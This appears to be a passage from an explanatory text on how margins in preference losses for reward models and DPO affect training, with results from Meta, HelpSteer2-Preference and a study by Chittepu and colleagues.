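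Meta dropped the margin from its next reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvement from the margin diminished as the data grew. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is still to use only which reply was preferred and discard the strength of the preference.

### Do adaptive margins help?

The rating m can multiply the loss, giving −m ln σ(Δ), instead of being added to the required lead. Clear preferences then count for more. This resembles slack rescaling, but it avoids the harder search that made slack rescaling unattractive for planning, because there is only one rival. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared the options on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better reply. The ordinary loss and the loss with a margin both scored 91.5, and the multiplied loss scored 92.7.

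Chittepu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) as the reward of a reply, so a margin can go into its loss in the same way. They used Llama-3.2-3B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored by language models.

Instead of collecting ratings, their own method asks an annotator which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the one for C over D, the amount by which C's reward currently exceeds D's becomes the margin for A over B. Training holds this margin fixed during each update, because otherwise the loss could fall simply by scoring D above C. The method has two versions. Random pairing mostly puts clear preferences in the stronger role, while balanced pairing puts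 every preference there equally often.

| Loss | Correct on held-out pairs | Wins against DPO without a margin |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, balanced pairing | 80.0% | 57.8% |

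Nobody reported this comparison of no margin, a fixed margin and a scaled margin for MMP on routes. Scaling hardly changed how many pairs the model ranked correctly, but it clearly improved the replies. The multiplied loss, which did best in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the fewest wins here. The version that ranked by far the most pairs correctly didn't produce the best replies. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it learned weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

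A reward model trained on UltraFeedback decided the wins, so it reflected the same preferences as the training data. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose language model, on 69% of 512 prompts. The difference between random pairing and margins from scores is also within the reported uncertainty. The difference was larger, 62.2% against 56.9%, in a test with 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly. But language models supplied both the scores and the comparisons, so the study doesn't show how well either kind of margin works with human raters.

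### Where the scale comes from

In MMP, how much worse a route really is depends on the unknown reward, so the designer had to use a substitute such as counting squares. A person who rates one reply as much better than another is reporting something close to the true difference in quality. Ratings therefore avoid the circularity, because the information comes from outside the learned reward. They can also handle the parallel street, since two equally good replies get a rating of "negligibly better" and a margin of 0, however few words they share.

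This works only because there are few enough comparisons for people to rate. Meta collected about 1.4 million, whereas a 20-by-20 grid has 35 billion routes. A planner needs a dissimilarity for every route it might consider, which is too many to rate by hand.

Ratings also bring errors that a count of squares doesn't have. The categories are words, and someone has to turn them into numbers. Meta's two scales kept the same ratios, but the ratings give no basis for making "significantly better" three times "slightly better", and the example of politeness and accuracy showed that such ratios affect the learned trade-off. Raters also use scales differently. If one person scores two replies 5 and 2 and another scores them 4 and 3, they agree on the better reply, but the first person's margin is 3 and the second's is 1. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that such inconsistency is common even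 among annotators who agree on the better reply.

Some methods avoid collecting ratings by using a model to set the margin. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) bases it on the gap between two replies' reward scores. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) trains a reward model on the preferences, then uses its estimated gaps to weight the loss as if they were correct. This brings back part of the circularity, because if the reward model wrongly estimates a large gap, the next model will learn a large gap too.

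Comparing preferences lies between the two, because people decide which gap is larger but the model in training determines the size of each margin. When the gap for one preference widens, the margin rises for every preference that an annotator judged stronger than it, and those gaps then widen too. Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss could explode, and they had to cap the margins and compute them from a slowly changing copy of the model.
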